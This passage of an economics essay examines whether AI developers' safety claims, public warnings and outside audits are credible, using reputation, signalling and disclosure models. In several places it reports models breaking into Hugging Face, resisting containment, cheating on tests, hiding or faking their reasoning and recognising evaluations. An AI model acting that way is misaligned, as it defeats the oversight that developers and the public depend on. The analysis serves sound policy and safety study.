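Suppose customers pay a developer a premium of 10 a year for being safe, and the developer discounts future income at 10% a year. The premium is worth 10/0.10 = 100 today. Suppose also that the developer could save 60 once by secretly skipping its precautions, but customers would catch it immediately. It would lose 100 to gain 60, so even a completely insincere developer would take the precautions.

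The result changes if customers take years to find out, because the developer keeps collecting the premium in the meantime. If they take *T* years, the developer loses only the income after that, which is worth 100/1.1ᵀ today.

| Years until customers find out | Today's value of the lost premium | Yearly premium needed to prevent cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 62 | 9.7 |
| 10 | 39 | 15.6 |
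| 20 | 15 | 40.4 |

With a premium of 10, cheating is profitable if it will stay secret for more than about five and a half years. Doubling the premium to 20 raises that threshold to about twelve and a half years, so even a large increase in the premium can't deter cheating that would take very long to detect.

Klein and Leffler also explain why companies that charge a premium invest in things that would be worthless if customers left, such as a logo or an advertising campaign. Competition pushes these companies to spend the extra profit on attracting customers, and the investment shows that they are counting on future sales. Anthropic's image as the careful AI company is an asset of this kind because, unlike its chips, it couldn't be sold to a rival.

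Anthropic's reputation for safety may be worth billions of dollars. Mowshowitz gives the company's adjusted operating margin as 11% of its third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, or about $7.4 billion a year at that rate. If 5% of that profit depended on its reputation for safety, that reputation would earn about $370 million a year and be worth $3.7 billion at a 10% discount rate. A six-week delay to a new model might cost Anthropic about $385 million in revenue, so even a 10% chance of immediate exposure would roughly cancel what it could gain by secretly skipping the delay. The 5% is a guess, though, and business customers who care mostly about price may pay nothing extra for safety.

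The bond also depends on future customers. Like a reputation for honesty, it is worth little to a developer that expects the AI race to end soon or is close to bankruptcy. It does little to prevent a shortcut that could cause a global catastrophe, because there might be no market left to punish the developer in.

### Which kinds of safety can customers see?

AI safety includes both what economists call experience qualities and what they call credence qualities. Customers can judge an experience quality, such as whether a restaurant's food tastes good, by using the product, but they can't judge a credence quality, such as whether a mechanic's repair was necessary, even afterwards.

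| What a developer may promise | Who would notice a failure | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| The model won't refuse harmless requests | The user | Within minutes |
| The model won't delete a customer's files | The customer | Within hours or days |
| Nobody will read private conversations | Usually nobody, until a leak or an investigation | After months or years |
| Thieves can't steal the model | Perhaps only the thief | Possibly never |
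| The model won't help build a biological weapon | Outside testers, or investigators after an attack | Possibly never |

The bond is strongest for the promises at the top of the table, which developers would also have the most reason to keep without it. Cheating on the promises at the bottom may take so long to detect that even a large premium wouldn't prevent it. A developer could then earn a reputation by being reliable in everyday use and collect a premium for protections that nobody has examined.

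A label can inform buyers about a quality they can't see. *Security Update Labels* (2019) tested labels stating how long a manufacturer guaranteed security updates for internet-connected household devices. In a choice experiment with more than 1,400 people, the guarantee accounted for 8% to 35% of the influence on their choices and mattered most for products they considered risky. So people will reward security they can't inspect if someone describes it in terms they can compare. A manufacturer can still lie on the label, but customers can easily tell when a promised update doesn't arrive.

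### What happened to green claims

Environmental claims raise the same problem, since drivers can't tell at the pump how carefully an oil company drills. BP ran a "Beyond Petroleum" advertising campaign from 2000 to 2008 that presented the company as environmentally responsible. In 2010, one of its wells in the Gulf of Mexico exploded and caused an enormous oil spill.

In *Advertising and Environmental Stewardship* (2020), Barrage, Chyn and Hastings compared American gas stations before and after BP's 2010 oil spill. In the month after the spill, BP stations' profit margins fell by 2.9 cents a gallon and their sales volume fell by 4.2%, so customers punished the company. But prices fell less where people had seen more of BP's green advertising before the spill. Barrage and colleagues concluded that companies may have a reason to advertise environmental responsibility without investing in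 it.

In Klein and Leffler's account, BP's advertising should have increased the penalty for the spill, because it gave the company more of a reputation to lose. Instead it reduced the penalty, perhaps because drivers who had come to think of BP as responsible saw the spill as bad luck. Customers might give a developer with a strong reputation for safety the same benefit of the doubt after an accident. That would be fair if the reputation was accurate, but it would weaken the penalty when customers needed it.

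Customers can take years to discover a false claim. Volkswagen advertised "clean diesel" cars in the United States from about 2008, while its software switched on the full pollution controls only during official tests. Drivers could not tell. University researchers measured the emissions on the road, and the government exposed the scheme in 2015. In the example with a premium of 10, a delay of seven years reduces the value of the lost premium to about 51, less than the 60 saved by cheating. Cheating eventually cost Volkswagen more than $30 billion, but the company had presumably expected never to be caught.

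Some profitable claims are accurate. In *Charity as a Substitute for Reputation* (2012), Elfenbein, Fisman and McManus compared otherwise matching eBay listings by the same seller, with and without a promise to give part of the price to charity. Buyers responded better to the charity listings, especially when the seller was new and had little history to judge. Sellers who gave more to charity also received fewer complaints. They may have been more honest in general, or they may have expected to stay in business long enough for good service to pay. Either way, buyers could learn something true from the donation about a quality they couldn't see, even though donating was good for sales.

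A critic can't dismiss a safety claim just because the developer profits from it. If customers would discover a false claim within a year or two and leave, the profit gives even an insincere developer a reason to make the claim true. If customers would probably never find out, a larger profit mostly attracts developers who make the claim without doing the work, so the claim becomes weaker evidence of safety. A bank can test whether Claude invents loan terms and cancel its contract if it does, but it could use Claude for years without learning whether Anthropic's security would stop a thief from copying the model.

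## Developers' public warnings about their own products

Like most companies, AI developers tell customers that their products are safe, but their leaders also warn that the technology could escape human control or kill enormous numbers of people. These warnings have three common explanations.

A developer's warning about its own product may be an admission against interest. Companies rarely disparage what they sell, so one that does probably believes what it is saying. American courts accept some secondhand statements as evidence for a similar reason, when the statement went against the speaker's own interest.

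A developer's warning about its own product may also advertise it, because a dangerous model has to be a capable one. In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, jokes that a technology able to wipe out civilization can surely handle some work emails. Serazio thinks a warning can be sincere and still help sales.

Developers' warnings about their own products may also be a bid for rules that burden rivals. If AI is too dangerous for most companies to build, the government might allow only a few large ones to build it. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, calls this the most popular cynical explanation and argues that all such explanations are false.

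### One message about two hidden traits

Outsiders can't see how capable a developer's unreleased models are or how much the developer cares about safety. A warning can reveal one of these without the other.

Suppose that 50 of 100 developers have a powerful unreleased model and that 30 are sincere. The two traits are unrelated, so 15 developers have both. A developer that warns the public about its model loses 40, because the warning frightens customers and attracts regulators' attention. It also makes a commercial gain *g*, from looking powerful or from rules that hold back rivals. A sincere developer values alerting the public at 30. Developers with ordinary models stay silent, because they have nothing to warn about and customers would soon discover that a warning was false.

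| Commercial gain *g* | Sincere developer's net gain from warning | Insincere developer's net gain | Who warns | Chance that a developer that warns is sincere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −5 | −35 | Nobody | No warnings to judge |
| 20 | 10 | −20 | The 15 that are powerful and sincere | 1.00 |
| 50 | 40 | 10 | All 50 that are powerful | 0.30 |

A warning shows that a developer is sincere only if *g* < *c* < *g* + *v*, where *c* is the warning's cost to the developer, *g* is the benefit it brings even an insincere developer, and *v* is the value a sincere developer places on alerting the public. People who interpret a warning as an admission against interest assume that *g* is less than *c*, while those who interpret it as advertising or a push for regulation assume that *g* is greater than *c*.

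When the gain is 50, every warning is true, and outsiders learn exactly which developers have powerful models. But a developer that warns is no more likely to be sincere than one picked at random, so outsiders can't tell why a developer gave a warning just by showing that it is accurate.

The result would change somewhat if sincere developers were more likely to be powerful. If 20 of the 30 sincere developers were among the 50 powerful ones, and every powerful developer issued a warning, a warning would raise the chance of sincerity to 0.40.

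A warning about AI in general can show that a developer is sincere without showing whether it has a powerful model, because a developer doesn't need a powerful model to give one. If all 30 sincere developers gave such a warning and no insincere ones did, outsiders would learn who was sincere, but the chance that each of the 30 had a powerful model would still be 0.50.

### GPT-2 and the extinction statement

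In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write passable paragraphs on almost any subject, but released only a much smaller version. It said people might use the full model to produce fake news, spam and abuse. Critics called the warning hype. OpenAI released larger versions during the year and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

OpenAI had no product to sell in February 2019, so withholding GPT-2 cost it little revenue. But publicity was useful to OpenAI, which set up a company to raise money from investors the next month and received $1 billion from Microsoft in July. Its warning about GPT-2 correctly indicated that it was ahead in generating text but overstated the immediate danger. The warning may still have been sincere. According to Alexander, Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI at the time, constantly told colleagues that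 their work was too dangerous to release.

In March 2023, Elon Musk and others signed an open letter calling for a pause on training more powerful models. Musk founded xAI the same year, so the pause would have held back companies he was about to compete with. In May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. The statement said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

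The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk didn't mention any company's models or ask its signatories to do anything, so it was cheap talk. Prominent scientists with no AI product to sell also signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google. Their signatures made the danger more believable, but they weren't evidence that AI companies would give anything up to reduce it.

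### The warnings of September 2026

The warnings became much more urgent after the summer's break-ins by AI models. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, who had done research at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, announced that he was resigning from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making models do what their developers intend, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026).

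Four days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown (Amodei, 2026). His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. His second was that the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face had acted together against targets nobody had told them to attack. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable group of models could take over the entire internet.

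The essay proposed three steps: giving outside evaluators employee-level access at every frontier developer, limiting the pace of development across democratic countries, and trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

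The companies had a lot to gain. Anthropic was about to file for a public offering that many expected to be the largest ever. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) cites experts and former government evaluators who thought the companies wanted public favor and a chance to set the terms of their own oversight. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, said talk of extinction drew attention away from current harms, such as the military's use of AI to kill people. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic.

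The warnings also had downsides for the developers. Altman said OpenAI wouldn't go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence (AI far smarter than people). He treated the companies' warnings as an admission of the danger by "the very people building this technology."

Amodei's essay was only partly an admission, though. His main example of danger was an accident at a rival company, but he mentioned similar, less severe incidents at Anthropic. He also wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. A reader could conclude that AI is powerful, that carelessness makes it dangerous, and that Anthropic is careful, which is close to what Anthropic would want its marketing to convey.

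### Believing the warning but not the company

Most Americans seem to accept that AI is dangerous. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reported a September poll in which about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that most people wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) described an October poll in which 64% said AI was moving too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. About 8 in 10 considered it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control.

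These polls don't show how much the warnings changed anyone's mind, since the break-ins had also been in the news. The questions were about AI, not about whether the companies meant what they said.

Many influential people doubted the companies, and Olson argues that this distrust is the main obstacle to a quick pause. Someone has to check that developers are slowing down, and critics don't trust the most likely candidates. Anthropic suggested METR, which had investigated the Hugging Face break-in, but skeptics pointed to financial and personal ties between METR and Anthropic. Many safety organizations employ former staff of OpenAI and Anthropic or accept free use of their models. Businesses that rely on cheap Chinese models, whose weights anyone can download, also feared that new rules would take those models away.

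A warning can convince people that a technology needs controls without convincing them that the company giving the warning should help design those controls. In Washington, some legislators begged the Speaker of the House to keep Congress in session to deal with the threat. President Trump called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China, and by the end of the month he and the companies had agreed to a voluntary accord.

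### Did the warnings come before the money?

Warnings about AI from people who had nothing to sell at the time were not advertising. Alexander points to the 62-page record of an October 2013 conversation in which Amodei debated the dangers of superintelligence with other people worried about AI. Amodei didn't work in technology then, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In a 2017 podcast, Amodei worried that companies would neglect safety in an "arms race" and hoped they could learn to cooperate.

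In 2013, *g* was roughly zero. The warning also required almost no sacrifice, so it wasn't a costly signal, but Amodei had no obvious reason to exaggerate. The warning is therefore good evidence that the fear was real, at least at the time. It is weaker evidence about Anthropic, which has thousands of employees and now public shareholders. Investors may also have preferred to back founders whose sincere beliefs made AI sound powerful.

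The call for a slowdown is much more recent than the fear. Amodei wrote that slowing down had made "little sense" in 2023, because researchers could learn little about controlling stronger models from the weak ones of the time. That argument is reasonable, but it also means that he first endorsed a slowdown when Anthropic had a lead to protect. The September warning wasn't simply a response to bad publicity, though. Axios' *Anthropic's warning to the world* (2026) reports that Amodei had already published a 38-page essay warning of "real danger" in January 2026, before the summer's incidents.

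Alexander also argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. The survey supports the warnings' accuracy, but an insincere developer could repeat an accurate warning because it was good for business.

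A warning is better evidence of the speaker's motives when the speaker gave up money to make it. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon probably gave up millions too. Their sacrifices don't make the executives who stayed any more believable, since Coxon resigned partly because the companies seemed to care more about winning than about safety.

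### What employees say in private

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen sources who described debates inside the two companies. They said that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be safely released, and that these models had been difficult or impossible to contain in some tests. This suggests that the companies' public warnings are not only marketing. If they were, the people who build the models should be calmer in private than their leaders are in public.

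The sources gave technical reasons. Training that rewards a model for passing tests also teaches it to cheat on them, and stronger models are better at cheating. Researchers used to catch this by reading the reasoning a model wrote before answering, but the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it. Some employees thought these problems were fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models.

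The sources were anonymous, and two dozen people are too few to establish what most employees think. Employees may also own shares that would gain value from talk of extraordinarily powerful models. But the report appeared five days after Anthropic went public, and a company that can't release its best models has less to sell. The sources also accused their own executives of being out of touch with the risks, a criticism that would be unlikely to appear in an advertisement.

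The employees' accounts therefore make the danger more believable but cast doubt on the companies' concern for safety. Several employees said they feared that executives would choose profits over safety. Anthropic replied that it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and six days later it postponed the release of its newest model. OpenAI said that its new safety requirements could slow its releases.

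An older account from inside OpenAI shows how much executives at one company can differ. In 2017, Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who proposed a coalition of AI labs to prevent a catastrophic arms race. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win. If Hedley's memory is accurate, a public warning from OpenAI would have expressed Amodei's views much better than Brockman's.

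### How investors and customers reacted

If warnings help sell AI products, companies should want to use them in advertisements. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found that they promoted efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. None of the examples in the article warns viewers that the product might kill them. Developers seem to consider danger a poor selling point when they pay to reach consumers.

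Developers might still think that warning about existential risk appeals to investors, who care more about how powerful AI will become. But Anthropic barely mentioned existential risk in its share-offering filing, which it wrote for investors.

Global markets dipped after the September endorsements, which suggests that investors took the idea of a slowdown seriously and disliked it. Anthropic's offering raised less than the $100 billion that people had expected it to seek, but there is no way to tell whether the warnings affected the amount. Investors may well have believed that AI was powerful enough to be dangerous while doubting that the companies would slow down much. If so, a warning would be profitable even for a company whose investors strongly opposed acting on it.

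### Whose business would the rules hurt?

A developer that wants rules only to burden its rivals should prefer rules that hurt those rivals more than itself. A testing requirement that costs every developer $20 million a year would take a fifth of the revenue of a company with $100 million in annual revenue, but about 0.03% of Anthropic's at its third-quarter rate. Anthropic has also asked the government to block sales of advanced chips to China, which would hurt Anthropic's Chinese rivals without directly costing Anthropic anything.

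Rules that slow development are harder to classify. If a law lets every developer improve its models by the same amount each year, the leader stays ahead. If it forbids anyone to go beyond a certain level of capability until safeguards improve, the leader has to wait while the others catch up. An insincere leader should strongly prefer the first kind of law.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a broader system for pacing development. The speed limit could be a real constraint on Anthropic, whose models help to build their successors. But according to the September essay, coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". By that account,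 a developer that supports coordinated pacing gives up little relative to its rivals.

Anthropic also asked for a law that would let the government block its most advanced models if they proved unsafe (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). The company had had to withdraw its two best models in June, so it knew how much such a power could hurt it. That makes the request stronger evidence of sincerity than support for a testing rule would be, though the company could still expect to influence how a new law defined "unsafe".

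Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators regardless of what its rivals did, and by November it had begun working with some. Altman made the same promise within hours of Anthropic's, and OpenAI later backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House proposal that would require evaluators at every frontier developer, so the promise does little to distinguish the two companies. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology says that outside testers can't change companies' behavior by themselves. If nobody has to fix what the evaluators find, even an insincere developer could let them in without changing anything it does.

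Berkowitz reported that on the night of Amodei's essay, David Sacks proposed a harsher test, daring OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down before any law required it. If they didn't, Sacks wrote, everyone would know that they had only been after regulatory capture or an election-season scare. But a refusal wouldn't prove this, because a sincere developer might also refuse to slow down alone if it expected a careless rival to overtake it. Slowing down alone would be much better evidence of a company's motives, because a company that only wanted rules to hold back its rivals would be letting those rivals get ahead.

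## Evidence outsiders can check, and what silence reveals

If a developer took up Sacks's dare and slowed down before any law required it, it would still have to prove that it had. It could do this through verifiable disclosure, which means sharing evidence that outsiders can check well enough to catch a falsehood. For example, it could let an inspector see how much computing power its training runs had used.

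Verifiable disclosure differs from cheap talk because a developer that hadn't slowed down would have no genuine records of a slowdown to show. It also differs from an ordinary costly signal, because an honest developer may be able to show its records with little effort or expense, while a dishonest one would have to forge them. But a developer can also decline to show anything, leaving outsiders to interpret its silence.

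### How silence can reveal the worst

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that hiding bad news can be futile. Suppose developers' safeguards are rated from 0 to 100, with every rating equally likely. Each developer can prove its rating for free, and outsiders trust each developer as much as they think its safeguards deserve.

If nobody disclosed, outsiders would expect a rating of 50 from everyone. Developers above 50 would then do better by disclosing. Once they did, the silent developers would average 25, so those above 25 would disclose too. The average would fall to 12.5, then 6.25, and so on until only a developer at 0 had nothing to gain by disclosing. Economists call this unraveling.

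Even an insincere developer with good safeguards wants credit for them, so unraveling doesn't depend on sincerity. The evidence therefore shows how good the safeguards are now, but not whether the developer will keep them next year. Unraveling also requires outsiders to be suspicious of silent developers, because if they kept expecting 50 from them, every developer below 50 could safely say nothing.

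Now suppose disclosure costs 15, perhaps in staff time and lost secrets. Let *t* be the rating at which a developer is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent. The silent developers have ratings from 0 to *t*, so they average *t*/2. Disclosing leaves the developer at *t* with *t* − 15, so

*t* − 15 = *t*/2

and *t* is 30. Developers above 30 disclose, and the silent ones average 15. A developer at 40 gets 25 by disclosing instead of 15, while one at 20 would get only 5 and stays silent.

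| Cost of disclosure | Developers that disclose | Average rating of the silent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | All above 0 | 0 |
| 5 | Those above 10 | 5 |
| 15 | Those above 30 | 15 |
| 30 | Those above 60 | 30 |
| 50 or more | None | 50 |

With a cost of 15, silence is still bad news, but it no longer identifies the worst developers. Outsiders underrate a silent developer at 28 by 13 points and overrate one at 2 by the same amount.

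### Why AI developers can stay silent

A developer may have no evidence to disclose. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that this possibility stops the unraveling even when disclosure is free. Suppose 25 of 100 developers have never tested their safeguards, and outsiders can't tell which ones. Of the other 75, those with ratings above about 33 disclose. That leaves 50 silent developers, 25 with no results and 25 hiding bad ones, so outsiders should assume a 50% chance that a silent developer is hiding something. An insincere developer could also avoid running a test if it feared the result.

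Anthropic's silence about one source of risk in February 2026 was an oversight, not concealment. Its first Risk Report, an assessment of the dangers its models pose, came out that month and didn't mention the platforms where contractors chatted with its models, because the company hadn't considered them a source of risk. The Next Web reported that those platforms were running without filters against biological weapons. After finding the gap, Anthropic revised its assessment of the February risk from "very low" to "low" and said that other unknown problems had become more likely.

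Test results can also mislead. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models might recognize tests more often than the company believes. "We have no evidence" is a weaker excuse when a law or the developer's own policy requires the test, or when outsiders know that the developer ran it.

Publishing some details of a developer's security would help thieves or attackers. A developer with excellent security has as much reason to hide its design as one with poor security, so outsiders can infer little about quality from silence about the design. But a developer could reveal when outsiders last tried to break in, and how many serious flaws it still hasn't fixed, without describing any of the flaws, so silence about those facts is more worrying.

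Disclosure also creates legal risk. A false statement can bring a penalty, and a true one can give a regulator or an injured customer evidence to use in court. A developer may therefore stay silent because its results are bad or because its lawyers are cautious. Outsiders can compare it with rivals under the same laws to judge which reason is more likely. If most rivals have published the same kind of result, the legal risk is probably bearable, and a developer that withholds its own is more likely to have a bad one.

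The hardest obstacle may be that there is no agreed way to measure safety. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove. Companies publish scores on tests of whether models behave as intended, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on those tests.

Without an agreed measure, a developer can also pick its best result. Suppose strong safeguards have a 90% chance of passing any one test and weak ones have a 20% chance, and outsiders initially consider the two equally likely. If outsiders choose a single test and the safeguards pass, the chance that they are strong rises to 82%. If the developer runs ten independent tests and truthfully publishes one pass, the chance rises only to 53%, because even weak safeguards will pass at least one test 89% of the time. Outsiders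 also learn little from silence about any particular test, since every developer is silent about most of the tests it could have run.

Cotra concludes that outsiders currently need investigators to produce more evidence, more than they need auditors to verify existing claims.

### How much outsiders can check today

System cards contain a lot of evidence, but developers choose what goes into them. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. These were among the most detailed reports available, and each included some useful details that the others left out. Such an omission is hard to justify on security grounds when a rival has published the same kind of detail.

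Outsiders can repeat some tests on a public model, but only with its safeguards on. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, argue that companies must test models and report the results both before and after adding safeguards. A model that refuses nearly all dangerous requests may still be able to answer them, which matters if someone steals the model or gets around its safeguards. Usually only the developer, or someone it gives access to, can test the model without safeguards.

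An outside evaluation in a system card may also depend mostly on what the developer tells the evaluator. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) assessed how well the model could do AI research. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It ran a few tests of its own during 10 business days of access. Anthropic could edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text.

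Anthropic's Risk Reports, which it introduced when it dropped its promise to pause, go further because some reviewers see a private version. Anthropic promised in version 3.0 of its policy to publish one every three to six months. It can redact the public version to obey the law or to protect trade secrets, public safety or privacy, among other reasons. It must get an external review only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions, and people inside Anthropic or its oversight bodies decide whether a report meets both conditions. Reviewers may criticize the report, the redactions or Anthropic's conduct, as long as they don't reveal confidential information.

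Reviewers have found problems that readers of the public reports would have struggled to see. In its February report, Anthropic used a staff survey to argue that its models couldn't automate research. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", and that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to support much of a conclusion. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it based that judgment on other evidence, including its own tests.

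The August report shows how a true statement can omit important information. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", without disclosing how close to 2 the speedup might be. In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

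In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but they thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Much of the evidence remains secret. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said this evidence included confidential details that could help its competitors move faster, which is a plausible reason. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that it had based them partly on redacted material. Readers therefore know where evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgment of it. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

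Government testing hasn't filled these gaps for the public. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that officials withheld key documents about the government's voluntary testing program, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them.

### What companies do with outside findings

Even when evaluators publish a problem, outsiders may not learn whether the company fixed it. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, is the largest attempt to find out. The center's researchers collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 separate findings about frontier models.

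The researchers then identified 211 findings that named a model or developer and described a possible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. They searched public records for each company's response to the 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk. A response counted only if it was a specific and proportionate measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, and the company had publicly linked it to the finding.

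They found no such response to 154 of the 179 findings, or 86%. Governments or other policymakers took up 40 of the 211, but only one case led to binding action.

The 86% is the share of findings with no documented response, and companies may have fixed some of those flaws. A company may fix a flaw without crediting the people who found it, because the credit would confirm the flaw to customers' lawyers or tell attackers where to look. Nobody outside the companies knows how often this happens. If companies publicly credit outsiders for every fix, the 25 documented responses mean they fixed only 14% of the findings, but if they credit one fix in four, they made about 100 fixes, or 56% of the findings.

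This silence is easier to end than most, because a company could tell the evaluator privately that it had fixed the problem, and the evaluator could then repeat the test and publish the result. The Belfer researchers compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transportation and finance. They recommend similar formal procedures for giving evaluators access, responding to their findings and checking the fixes.

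### What an auditor adds

An auditor can reduce the cost of disclosure by examining secret evidence and publishing only a conclusion. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives this as the reason for letting METR's staff see nearly as much as Anthropic's own employees do. In the earlier example, if an auditor cut the cost from 15 to 5, developers with ratings between 10 and 30 would also disclose.

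The auditor's conclusion is informative only if inadequate safeguards would probably have failed the audit. Suppose a developer's safeguards have a 50% chance of being adequate, and a good auditor passes 95% of adequate safeguards and 10% of inadequate ones. The table uses made-up figures to show the effects of the developer choosing, paying or limiting the auditor.

| Arrangement | Inadequate safeguards that pass | Chance that safeguards are adequate after a pass |
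|---|---|---|
| Independent auditor with full access | 10% | 90% |
| Developer tries three good auditors and publishes one pass | 27% | 79% |
| Auditor can't see where half of the inadequate safeguards fail | 53% | 64% |
| Auditor is lenient to keep a paying client | 70% | 58% |

Even the lenient auditor provides some evidence, since the chance was 50% before the audit. But outsiders who mistake that auditor for an independent one will be far too confident. The companies that signed the White House accord must hire auditors by December 31, and each can choose its own.

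METR did its evaluation of Mythos 5.1 unpaid, which removes one reason to be lenient. METR still depends on developers for access, and it says on its website that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have supplied free use of their models. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it isn't, because accounting rules would probably disqualify METR, it has too few staff, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. METR criticized the February report, which suggests that it isn't simply lenient, but friendly evaluators might still miss what a hostile one would look for.

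Neutral evaluators are hard to find. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with many members who worry about AI. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) notes doubts about both the science of evaluation and the evaluators' independence. An auditor with no ties to the industry may also lack the skill to notice a misleading test.

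A reviewer's right to publish may matter as much as who pays for the review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any of it, though it did neither. If developers can veto reviews, the published ones may be an unusually favorable selection.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns about exit clauses, which let a developer block a report so that the public learns only that a review took place. Even that is useful, because once outsiders know that an evaluator has finished, the developer can no longer claim to have no evidence, and an unpublished report looks bad. A developer's silence would be much easier to interpret if it announced every review beforehand. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI went further by giving METR confidential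 information for its Frontier Risk Report and letting it publish without their approval.

Cotra also proposes that evaluators publish as much of their evidence as possible. Readers would still have to trust the evaluators not to lie, but they could judge the reasoning and notice which evaluators were too friendly to developers.

### Brundage's case for better signals

Many of these problems arise because evidence of safety also contains secrets. Brundage argues that finding ways around this should be an urgent research priority. He wants developers to show credibly that their AI is benign, meaning it isn't a significant danger to third parties. Outsiders would need high confidence that a developer won't cause a catastrophe by accident or through poor security, that its statements about risks and uses are complete and accurate, and that it isn't planning deliberate harm. They would also need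 to detect any change of plan early enough to respond.

Verifying safety commitments is harder than testing one model, because the same AI system can be useful or harmful depending on who is using it. Brundage is encouraged by arms control. Rival countries have inspected each other's nuclear weapons sites, and inspectors routinely visit chemical factories without revealing trade secrets. AI also requires large quantities of chips, which governments can track.

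Brundage proposes first working out what information would convince outsiders without exposing too much. Governments would track computing power so that nobody could run a large secret project alongside the one on display. They would combine inspections and regulation with rewards for people anywhere in the world who report false claims, such as a lab's claim that the model it shows auditors is the one it uses. Researchers would develop better tools for this work, and developers and evaluators would try them in public pilot projects. Brundage bases these projects on a joint experiment in which American and Soviet scientists tested whether they could detect underground nuclear explosions.

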